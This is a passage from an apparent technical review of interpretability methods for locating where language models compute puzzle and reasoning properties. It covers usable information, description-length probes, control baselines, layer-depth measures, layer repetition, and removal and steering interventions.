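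Pimentel and colleagues are right that a powerful probe is not in itself a fault, but mutual information cannot show where a model computes something, because processing never adds information. They prove that the hidden states of a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same states. Similarly, the text of a Sudoku grid already determines both whether the top row contains a 4 and what the solution is, so the token embeddings of the whole grid contain as much information about either as any later layer does.

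Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that future work study "ease of extraction" instead, but they do not define it. Ease of extraction is the quantity that matters for localisation, because a layer can make a fact easier to read even though it cannot add information about the grid.

### Measuring how easily a probe can read a property

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure uncertainty by the best predictor in that family:

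H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | r) that any f in V can reach

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see the hidden state. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a property can have high mutual information but low usable information if V contains only linear predictors. For example, an MLP could recover the "country" feature at the second layer of the BlueDot puzzle, but a linear probe could not.

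Computation can create usable information. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the decrypted one helps a reader without the key. This example comes from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, who used the theory to measure what a layer adds to a simpler baseline B, such as the token's embedding. Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's score is not enough, because a layer may have lost something that B contains while gaining something else. They give one probe both vectors and another probe only the baseline:

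conditional score = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets join two vectors end to end, 0 is a vector of zeros, and Perf is the probe's performance. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in later layers when measured by plain subtraction. The conditional score showed that only the part already available in the embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context lasts into deeper layers. In a puzzle experiment, B could contain the number of filled cells and the length of the prompt, and the conditional score would measure what the hidden state adds to them.

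Another approach is to measure the effort that a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who knows the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits that the sender needs to transmit the labels. In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides train the same probe on the blocks sent so far:

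L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. Encoding 400 yes-or-no labels takes 400 bits without a probe. Suppose the first 25 take one bit each, and the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The other 375 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 82 bits. If the probe instead stays at chance for the first 200 labels and then reaches 0.9, the total is 230 bits. The second total is higher because the probe needed more labels to reach the same performance.

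Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's control task. At ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy alone the embeddings would seem to encode the random tags better. The online code length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of the ten probe settings at this layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

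### Untrained networks

A further control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper averages the hidden states of an untrained BERT transformer over each of 300 film reviews, and a simple probe can still predict with some accuracy whether a review is positive. This is possible because random layers do not erase their input, so the hidden states still carry some information about words like "awful".

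Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. The probe's accuracy at tagging parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but its online description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. With puzzles, the same baseline shows how much of a probe's score is possible when random layers pass the digits along. In a similar test on Othello-GPT, MLP probes made far more errors on the randomised network than on the trained one.

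*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends subtler comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model. These are more informative for localisation because a fully random network differs from the trained one at every layer.

### Perfect accuracy without evidence of reasoning

None of these controls rules out a surface cue. If every deductive problem in a dataset has four answer options and every abductive problem has two, a simple probe can learn the difference from a few examples and still fail on random labels, so its selectivity will be high and its description length short. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the target property, but this follows only if nothing else in the data predicts the target.

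Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, deliberately reproduced a common design with this flaw. They gave Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers, 250 problems from each of three benchmarks:

- LogiQA 2.0 stood for deduction, which draws conclusions that must follow from the premises. Its questions have four options.
- ARC-Challenge stood for induction, which generalises from examples. It contains science questions, also with four options.
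- αNLI stood for abduction, which looks for the best explanation. It gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses explains them better.

The team stored the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer and trained linear probes to predict the type of reasoning. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32, 80% of the way through the model.

All the prompts ended with the same words, so the last token's embedding was the same in all of them, and any information that distinguished the benchmarks had to reach that token through attention. The rise with depth may therefore reflect this transfer of information rather than reasoning.

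Sahoo and colleagues then checked for format cues. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, which was inevitable because each reasoning type came from its own benchmark. Accuracy stayed near perfect when they removed αNLI so that every problem had four options. For the main test, they used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. New probes on what remained scored about 33.5%, against a chance level of 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

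That conclusion does not follow, because the test would have given almost the same result whatever the hidden states contained. Regressing on the source estimates the average hidden state m for each benchmark, and subtracting it leaves

r = h − m

The residuals in all three groups then average to about zero, so logistic regression can do no better than chance, as with the "country" feature. Even if the model had a perfect signal for deduction and no trace of format, subtracting the LogiQA average would have removed that signal, because every deductive problem came from LogiQA.

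Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and propose removing only option count and response length in future work. Removing even response length is doubtful, because the model writes its response after the probed hidden state, and one type of reasoning may take more words than another. The experiment shows that this design cannot distinguish reasoning type from source, but leaves open whether Qwen3-14B represents reasoning type.

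The paper's figure of 33.3% accuracy for a probe given only the number of options also looks wrong. Two options always mean abduction, so the probe can get those 250 problems right, and guessing "deduction" for all the others gets another 250. That is 500 out of 750, or 66.7%, so option count is a much stronger cue than the paper reports.

Two further tests do not settle the question. In one, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they treat as barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. Over several hundred solutions, a gap of nine points is very unlikely to be luck, but it could come from the benchmarks' different vocabularies.

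The other test was steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The team used the difference between the average hidden states for two reasoning types, and tested it on up to 15 problems that the model had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size (p = 0.286). With 15 problems, that is a difference of little more than one. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it is weak evidence that the direction plays no causal role.

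### Varying format and reasoning independently

A better experiment would present every type of reasoning in every format. Suppose a probe trains on deductive problems with four options and abductive problems with two, and the test set swaps the formats. The probe will get every test problem right if it relies only on the type of reasoning, and every one wrong if it relies only on the number of options. Training on all four combinations would instead test whether information about the type of reasoning is available at all when option count no longer helps.

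*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that comes close to separating reasoning from surface cues. Its 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems use the same 27 sets of terms and the same eight patterns of premises, and each has three answer options. In one example, the premises are that all things that were in the bag are white and that these balls are white. The answer is that the balls were in the bag if the task is to find an explanation, but "neither" if the task is to find what follows, because white balls can come from elsewhere.

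The instructions still differ because only the abductive prompts ask for an explanation. A probing experiment would need several wordings of each instruction, with some held out for testing. A probe could also succeed by detecting problem difficulty, since GPT-4 without worked examples solved 72.2% of the deductive problems but only 41.7% of the abductive ones.

### Text and position baselines

When researchers cannot redesign the dataset, they can measure how well surface cues alone predict the labels. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* for eight operations that models carry out in written solutions to mathematics problems, including recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. They trained probes to identify the operation from each passage's hidden states, and simpler classifiers to identify it from the passage's position or its words.

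| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Across three models, probes on hidden states scored between 0.041 and 0.097 higher than the better of two word-based classifiers, measured by AUROC averaged over the eight operations. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.437 above chance, but four-fifths of that gain can be achieved using the words alone.

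Jeong and colleagues then tested whether keywords or position in the solution explained the remaining performance. On passages containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, the probes still scored 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. Within narrow ranges of position, scores stayed between 0.916 and 0.973. So the probes do not rely only on keywords or on how far the solution has progressed.

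The word-based classifiers ignored word order, and GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading the text, so a strong enough reader could recover the labels without any hidden states. The experiment shows that hidden states contain more information than word counts do, but not that they contain anything about these operations that is missing from the text.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares probes with a classifier that reads only the text. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin used a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of solutions to logic problems, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used only the probabilities the model had assigned to those tokens. DeBERTa, a language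 model fine-tuned on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, reached 0.770.

Question difficulty also explained much of the hidden states' apparent advantage. On 1,164 new questions, Kirin added features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps to the baseline, which then scored 0.681, compared with 0.683 for hidden states. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

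Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, so it was detecting something in addition to difficulty. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 75%.

Kirin also describes an easy mistake in such comparisons. Earlier versions of the paper compressed a handful of surface features together with 24,576 hidden-state coordinates. This left the surface features with almost no weight, so the "combined" probe relied almost entirely on the hidden states. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

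### Another model's hidden states

A second language model is a more demanding baseline than word counts, because it can extract far more from a question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its future errors that other models' hidden states lack. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, one using its own hidden states and the others using the hidden states of other models reading the same question.

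On the full test sets, Llama and Qwen gained no advantage from using their own hidden states to predict their errors. Gemma gained about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that its representations are better in general.

A tie on the full set is hard to interpret because pairs of models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of questions, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states can predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict Gemma's success and invert it to get Llama's.

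Where the models disagreed, each model's own hidden states gave an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on all three factual datasets, but no significant advantage in mathematics. The factual gap appeared at depths of about 0.25 to 0.40 and grew towards the later layers, which is consistent with models retrieving different facts from memory. The size of the gap should be interpreted cautiously, because on these questions any signal of the other model's own success points to the wrong answer. However, the probe could be misled in this way only if hidden states held some model-specific signal.

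The team also reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes trained on the target model's hidden states for this stripped text kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems. Much of the apparent ability of a model to anticipate its own errors may therefore be familiarity with the topic.

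This baseline suits properties that differ between models, such as which questions they get wrong, but it is less useful for puzzle states. If two models can solve a Sudoku, both should represent which digits a row contains, so equal accuracy from their probes would not count against either probe.

### Data splits and a checklist

These comparisons also depend on keeping related examples on the same side of the split. In earlier work, Kirin built several rows of data from each question and split the rows at random, so the probe had already seen rows from the same questions as its test examples. Splitting by question fixed this. Even then, probes for ranking candidate answers scored between 0.33 and 0.42 when Kirin trained them on shuffled labels, although chance was 0.28. Kirin has not found the reason, and therefore compares each probe with its own shuffled control instead of theoretical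 chance.

For puzzle and ontology probes, a sound experiment would meet these conditions:

- **Split by puzzle.** Keep all versions of a grid together, including rotations, partly solved stages and copies with the digits relabelled.
- **Split by entity.** Hold out names and classes, so that a probe cannot succeed by remembering that zorps are flims. Assigning invented words to new roles in each prompt also helps.
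- **Split by template.** Hold out whole wordings and layouts, and present every class label in each of them.
- **Test the probe's own capacity.** Attach random labels to something that recurs in the data, and run the same probe on an untrained network.
- **Test the cues.** Report scores for position, prompt length, difficulty and a strong text reader on the same test examples.
- **Check the correction.** Before regressing out a feature, make sure that it does not determine the label.

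## What probe accuracy at each layer says about location

Suppose a probe for "the top row contains a 4" passes all these checks on a 32-layer model. Its accuracy is close to chance up to layer 9, climbs to 92% by layer 14, stays there until layer 26 and falls to 80% at the last layer. The high scores in the middle layers don't show that the model checks rows there, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. A high score at a layer means the information is available at that layer, but the model may have computed it earlier.

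### Rise, peak, plateau and decline

The first rise in probe accuracy is the best evidence about location. If a probe fails after layer 9 and succeeds after layer 10 at the same token, something in layer 10 made the property easier to read there. The MLP block may have derived the property from information already present at that token, or attention may have copied it from another token where the model had computed it earlier. Probing the hidden state between attention and the MLP block can distinguish these cases, as Nanda and colleagues did for empty squares in Othello.

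Probe accuracy peaks at the layer where this kind of probe can most easily decode the information. Later layers can strengthen a signal or remove unrelated information around it, so accuracy may keep rising long after the decisive step in the computation.

A plateau would be expected if the model computed the property once and then left it unchanged, so it is not evidence that the layers along the plateau still work on the property or use it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar plateau in a small transformer that takes six hidden reasoning steps instead of writing out a chain of thought. The model computes s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1 and then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1, both modulo 50. Probes could read s₂ at all six steps with near certainty. Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong x₂ and copied in hidden states from a correct run. Copying the state just before the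 first step could restore every answer, copying at the first and second steps restored about 80% and 70%, and copying at later steps restored none. A second test, which blocked the answer token's attention to all but one step, found that any of the first four steps could supply the value. The two tests therefore agree only about the last two steps, where probes could read the value but the model apparently did not use it. A property can likewise remain readable in later layers after the model has stopped using it.

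A decline in probe accuracy in the last layers has several possible causes. These layers prepare the prediction of the next token and may overwrite information that is no longer needed for it. They may also store the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read, like the "country" feature in the BlueDot puzzle.

A depth profile is also an average over examples, so individual sentences can differ from it. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tracks probe predictions across BERT's layers for single sentences, including one in which a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probes first classified Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the team, once the probes could identify Toronto as the object of "smoked". On average, the probes could identify entities at earlier layers than who did what to whom, but in this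 sentence the correct entity label came later.

### Token position and the best layer

The layer at which a probe finds a fact can depend on which token the probe reads. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and searched the hidden states for the intermediate entity, John Lennon. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when they read the last token of the song's name, and at layer 15.3 when they read the last token of the prompt. These layers are 0.28 and 0.48 of the way through the model, so only the second is in the middle third.

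Token position matters even more when a model writes out its reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from hidden states along its chain of thought. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The probability the probe gave the correct answer rose from 0.51, no better than guessing, after the model had counted the second-to-last digit to 0.97 after it had counted the last. Averaging over all tokens would have obscured this jump.

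Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates its reported accuracy. If probes at 32 layers guessed at random on 80 balanced examples and their errors were independent, the best would score about 62% on average. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data avoids this problem.

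When probe accuracy is nearly the same across several layers, which layer scores highest is largely a matter of chance. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined an earlier result on verb tense and noted that accuracy at layers 6 and 11, out of 12, differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer for each sentence, and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. On one task, the standard deviation of the most heavily weighted layer across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

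### Why the average layer is a weak summary

To avoid depending on a single peak, some researchers report the accuracy-weighted average layer:

c = Σ l·aₗ / Σ aₗ

Here aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l, and dividing c by the highest layer number gives a depth between 0 and 1. Diera and Scherp (2026) use this measure in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* and find values near 0.5 for every relation and model they tested.

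The measure gives values near 0.5 almost regardless of the data. Take 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with an accuracy of 0.75 at each. The average layer is 15.5, and 15.5/31 is exactly 0.50, although nothing happens in the middle. Now raise the last ten layers to 0.84:

c = (0.75 × 231 + 0.84 × 265) / (22 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.84) = 395.85 / 24.9 ≈ 15.9

The numbers 231 and 265 are the sums of the layer numbers in the two groups. The depth is now 0.51, so a profile that improves only in the last third still looks "middle", because the flat 0.75 accounts for 24 of the 24.9 units of weight.

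Even if accuracy is at chance (0.5) for the first 22 layers and perfect for the last ten, the average depth is only 0.58. For a balanced yes-or-no target, any profile with accuracies between 0.5 and 1 gives an average depth between 0.41 and 0.59, so it always falls in Panchal's middle third, wherever the model computes the property. Subtracting chance accuracy before averaging removes this limit, but the profile with a late rise to 0.84 still scores only 0.54.

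Tenney and colleagues used a different summary, the expected layer, which weights each layer by its gain in score:

E = Σ l·(Sₗ − Sₗ₋₁) / Σ (Sₗ − Sₗ₋₁)

The profile that rises from 0.75 to 0.84 at layer 22 has no other change, so E is correctly 22, a depth of 0.71. E is undefined for a flat profile because there is no gain to locate. The formula fails when scores fall. If a score rises by 0.30 at layer 10 and drops by 0.20 at layer 30, E is (3 − 6)/0.10 = −30, which is not a layer. Tenney and colleagues mostly avoided this by giving each probe a weighted mix of all layers up to l, so adding a layer rarely lowered the score. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the same formula to study how models build the grammatical structure of sentences.

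Tenney and colleagues' two measures gave different locations. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights that the probes learned to give each layer were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to shortcuts that solve easy examples. Niu and colleagues object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. The model has not necessarily done twice as much work by layer 20 as by layer 10. The same objection applies to depth fractions, which are useful for comparing models but do not show that two models have reached the same stage.

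### Better measures of location

Onset is the lowest layer at which the probe beats its control and keeps beating it at the next few layers. To get a confidence interval, researchers can resample the test puzzles many times, using the same resampled puzzles at every layer, and record the onset each time. Onset depends on the size of the test set because the accuracy needed to clearly beat chance falls from about 61% with 80 balanced examples to 52% with 2,000. A gradual rise therefore appears to start earlier in a larger set, so a fair comparison of puzzles and ontologies needs test sets of equal size. Another option is to report the layer at which the score reaches half its total gain.

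Gains between adjacent layers are easier to detect when researchers compare the two layers' results on each example. Suppose accuracy on 80 puzzles rises from 60% to 70% from one layer to the next. If the scores are treated as independent samples, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.18). But if ten puzzles changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, a paired test gives p ≈ 0.04.

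Testing a probe on a different layer can show whether the residual stream carries information forward unchanged or the model re-encodes it. If a probe trained at layer 12 still works unchanged at layer 20, the property lies in much the same direction at both layers. If it fails but a new probe trained at layer 20 succeeds, the model has re-encoded the property. Hidden states also tend to grow with depth, which can throw off a probe's threshold without affecting its direction, so AUROC is a better score here than accuracy.

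The logit lens needs no trained probe, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the task itself. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens the model would predict. However, it can miss information that the model has not yet converted into a prediction. In the two-hop experiments, Biran and colleagues instead used Patchscopes, which copies each hidden state into a second prompt that gets the model to name and describe an entity. Patchscopes recovered entities from early layers where they were not yet among the logit lens's top tokens.

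These measures all show where information can be read. Patching, which replaces a single hidden state at one layer and observes the output, tests whether the model depends on the information at that point. It still does not identify which layer computed the information, because the replaced state includes the output of every earlier layer.

### Where probes tend to do best

The broadest evidence for middle layers comes from tasks other than reasoning. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's hidden states as text embeddings for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering documents. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet specialised in predicting the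 next token.

They tested this explanation on vision models. Accuracy kept rising to the last layer in four models that do not predict images piece by piece, but it peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which does. This supports a link between the mid-layer peak and next-token training, but BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, also did better at intermediate layers. Whatever the cause, a layer that is good for sorting documents by topic may not be the layer where a model rules out a digit in a puzzle.

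More abstract properties seem to become readable later than surface ones. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.1 could identify a text's language and tense in early layers, while scores for its subject and truth peaked in the middle layers.

In the planning study, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, and a 28-layer model they had trained on 12 tasks, including logic puzzles. Their probe passes a hidden state through a small nonlinear network and then through the model's output layer. Final answers were easiest to predict between the middle and the end of the stack, and the researchers concentrated their analysis on layer 48 of the larger model and layer 21 of the smaller. Both layers have a depth fraction of 0.75, above Panchal's middle third. The probe was trained to predict the final answer, which a model may represent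 in later layers than the facts the answer depends on.

Encoder models, which read the whole input at once, can also rely on their higher layers for logic. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, found that these layers contributed most to judging whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. But they fine-tuned the models with a classifier attached to the last layer, which may itself move the solution to higher layers.

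### Questions that need two facts

Two-hop questions are better suited to locating reasoning, because the second step needs the result of the first. A model has to identify John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono from "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". Biran and colleagues built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer". They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer where the intermediate entity appeared at the last token of "Imagine" and the first layer where the final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt.

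| Model | Layers | Intermediate entity, model right | Intermediate entity, model wrong | Final answer, model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

When the models answered correctly, the first hop appeared at average depth fractions of 0.14 to 0.34 and the second at 0.38 to 0.51. Biran and colleagues say the second hop happens in later layers, but these are middle layers by Panchal's definition. The averages cover only the cases where Patchscopes found the entity, which for the first hop was 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions.

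The paper's title refers to its explanation of failures. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. The evidence in the table is mixed. The first hop came three layers later in failures than in successes for LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

A back-patching experiment further supports the explanation. Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt and let the model continue. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token. However, they counted a failure as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has several hundred combinations. Some would probably succeed by luck, and they report no comparison with random changes of the same size.

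The survey by Pan and colleagues describes later work that refines this account. Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that models often fail because their upper layers promote the intermediate entity above the correct answer, so that a model might reply "John Lennon", for example. Accuracy improved substantially when they added a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other tokens. This fits Biran and colleagues' view that the order of the layers is part of the problem. Yu and colleagues also found that even a one-hop question passes through several stages in different layers. Ye and colleagues found that models began to generalise when hidden states for the same intermediate entity formed clusters in the middle layers.

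Inference over a class hierarchy may not have a single location. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through trees, and it climbed one level of the tree per layer. If larger models do something similar, the layer at which a probe detects "Milo is a grent" should depend on the number of links between "Milo" and "grent".

### Skipping and repeating layers

Researchers can also change which layers run instead of reading hidden states. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped and repeated every contiguous block of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and measured accuracy on exam questions from six subjects. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated blocks that spanned layer 6. Skipping layers beyond 25 made little difference. Repeating layers 18 to 22, at depth fractions of 0.50 to 0.61, improved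 accuracy the most, without retraining.

Other experiments point to similar depths. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) trained models to repeat one of six four-layer blocks. Models that repeated the third or fourth block, which together make up the middle third of the layers, did consistently well, and repeating the third was often best on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from repeating layers in frozen models.

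Middle layers may tolerate repetition better than outer layers for a reason unrelated to reasoning. A block can run twice only if its output resembles the input it was trained on, and middle layers share a more similar format than outer ones do. Early layers could contribute just as much to solving a puzzle and still fail when repeated. Skipping a block causes a related problem, because every later layer then receives input unlike any it received in training. A drop in puzzle accuracy is therefore evidence about reasoning only if skipping the same block does less harm on tasks that require no inference.

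Searching for the best block has the same problem as choosing the best layer on test data. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that useful blocks are three to five layers long and that shifting one by a single layer removes the gain or makes the model worse. It presents this as evidence that a reasoning circuit has precise boundaries. But a 40-layer model has about 110 candidate blocks, and a block that ranked first by luck would also lose its advantage when shifted. For each wrong answer from six models, Westerhoff and colleagues searched for a combination of skipped and repeated layers that would correct it. Undoing a single change usually brought the error back, which is hard to reconcile with a stable reasoning block that only needs more computation.

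*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) cites work by another group that found the best block to repeat at depths of 0.45 to 0.60 across nine architectures. It then compares models that repeat a block with otherwise identical models that do not, after the same short training on reasoning. With 0.8 billion parameters, the repeating model averaged 48.3% on two mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2% for the other. Part of the gain came from answers that would otherwise have run out of space, but the repeating model still did better when both had to stop and answer in time. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained nothing from repetition, even on harder benchmarks where they had plenty of room to improve. Repeating the middle layers therefore does not reliably improve reasoning, even though those layers tolerate repetition best.

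## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model's hidden states can contain information that never affects its output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they add one neuron to a layer of a language model. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and no later component reads it. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, although a probe on that layer can identify the subject's gender perfectly.

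Real models aren't designed to have neurons like this, but their hidden states can contain information the model doesn't use, for other reasons. Later components multiply the hidden state by weight matrices. If every such matrix W gives Wd = 0 for some direction d, information that varies only along d can't affect the output. If Wd is small but not zero, the effect will be weak. The residual stream also carries results forward after the model has finished using them, as in the later reasoning steps of Liang and Pan's small transformer.

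To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change that property inside the model and see what happens to the output. They can remove the property, shift the hidden state in a chosen direction, or replace all or part of the state with the corresponding values from another run.

### Removing a property

Removal deletes the part of the hidden state that carries the property:

h′ = (I − P)h

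Here I is the identity matrix and P is the projection onto the subspace that the researcher wants to delete. For a single direction d of length 1, this subtracts the component of h along d. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the direction that distinguishes one language from another, sets that component to its average instead of zero:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

This keeps the edited state closer to the ones that later layers normally receive.

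In 2021, Elazar and colleagues based a method called amnesic probing on this idea. They delete a property from the model's internal representation, let the model finish computing and measure how much its predictions change. If deleting "the top row contains a 4" makes a model fill in Sudoku cells less accurately, the model was probably using that fact.

Deleting the probe's weight vector w is usually not enough. If the averages of the two classes differ by Δμ, they still differ by (I − P)Δμ afterwards, which is zero only when w and Δμ are parallel. A newly trained probe can use any remaining difference. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a probe, deletes its direction and repeats the process on the result. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates in one step the smallest edit that makes the class averages equal. This reduces a linear probe to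 guessing, as in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment.

Such methods can miss properties that the model stores nonlinearly. In the BlueDot puzzle, examples with and without the "country" feature already have the same average at the second layer, so LEACE would change nothing, even though the network uses the feature. Removal can also delete information about other properties. If rows that contain a 4 tend to have more filled cells, deleting the direction for the 4 may also delete part of the cell count. Attention at a later layer can also bring the deleted information back from other tokens.

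The usual control is to delete a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This is a weak control because two random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.05% of the variance in the hidden states, so deleting them does almost nothing. Nearly any two directions estimated from data contain more variance, and deleting them may do more damage whether or not they encode the property. Principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most, are a stricter baseline, but they can be too strict because they may encode the property themselves. Random directions with the same variance as the deleted ones are therefore a useful third comparison. Researchers should also test the edited model on unrelated tasks. If it can no longer solve Sudoku or complete an ordinary sentence, the deletion removed more than a specific fact about a row.

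### Steering, and why a probe's weights can point the wrong way

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If v represents a property that the model uses, adding it should make the corresponding outputs more likely, and subtracting it should make them less likely. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disrupt the model, so the minimum control is a random vector of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* uses this control. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the direction being tested.

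The probe's weight vector seems the obvious choice for v, but it is often a poor one. Suppose s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the property is present, n is unrelated noise, and the hidden state has two coordinates:

h = (s + n, n)

The best linear probe has weights w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise n and leaves s. When s changes, the hidden state moves only along (1, 0), so steering along w would also shift the second coordinate, which carries no information about s. That shift could disturb later components that use n.

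Haufe and colleagues explained this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If s has variance 1 and n has variance σ², this gives

Σw = ((1 + σ²) − σ², σ² − σ²) = (1, 0)

which is the direction along which the states really differ. The model's later layers might still read the property along some other direction, so the corrected vector needs testing too.

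Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions:

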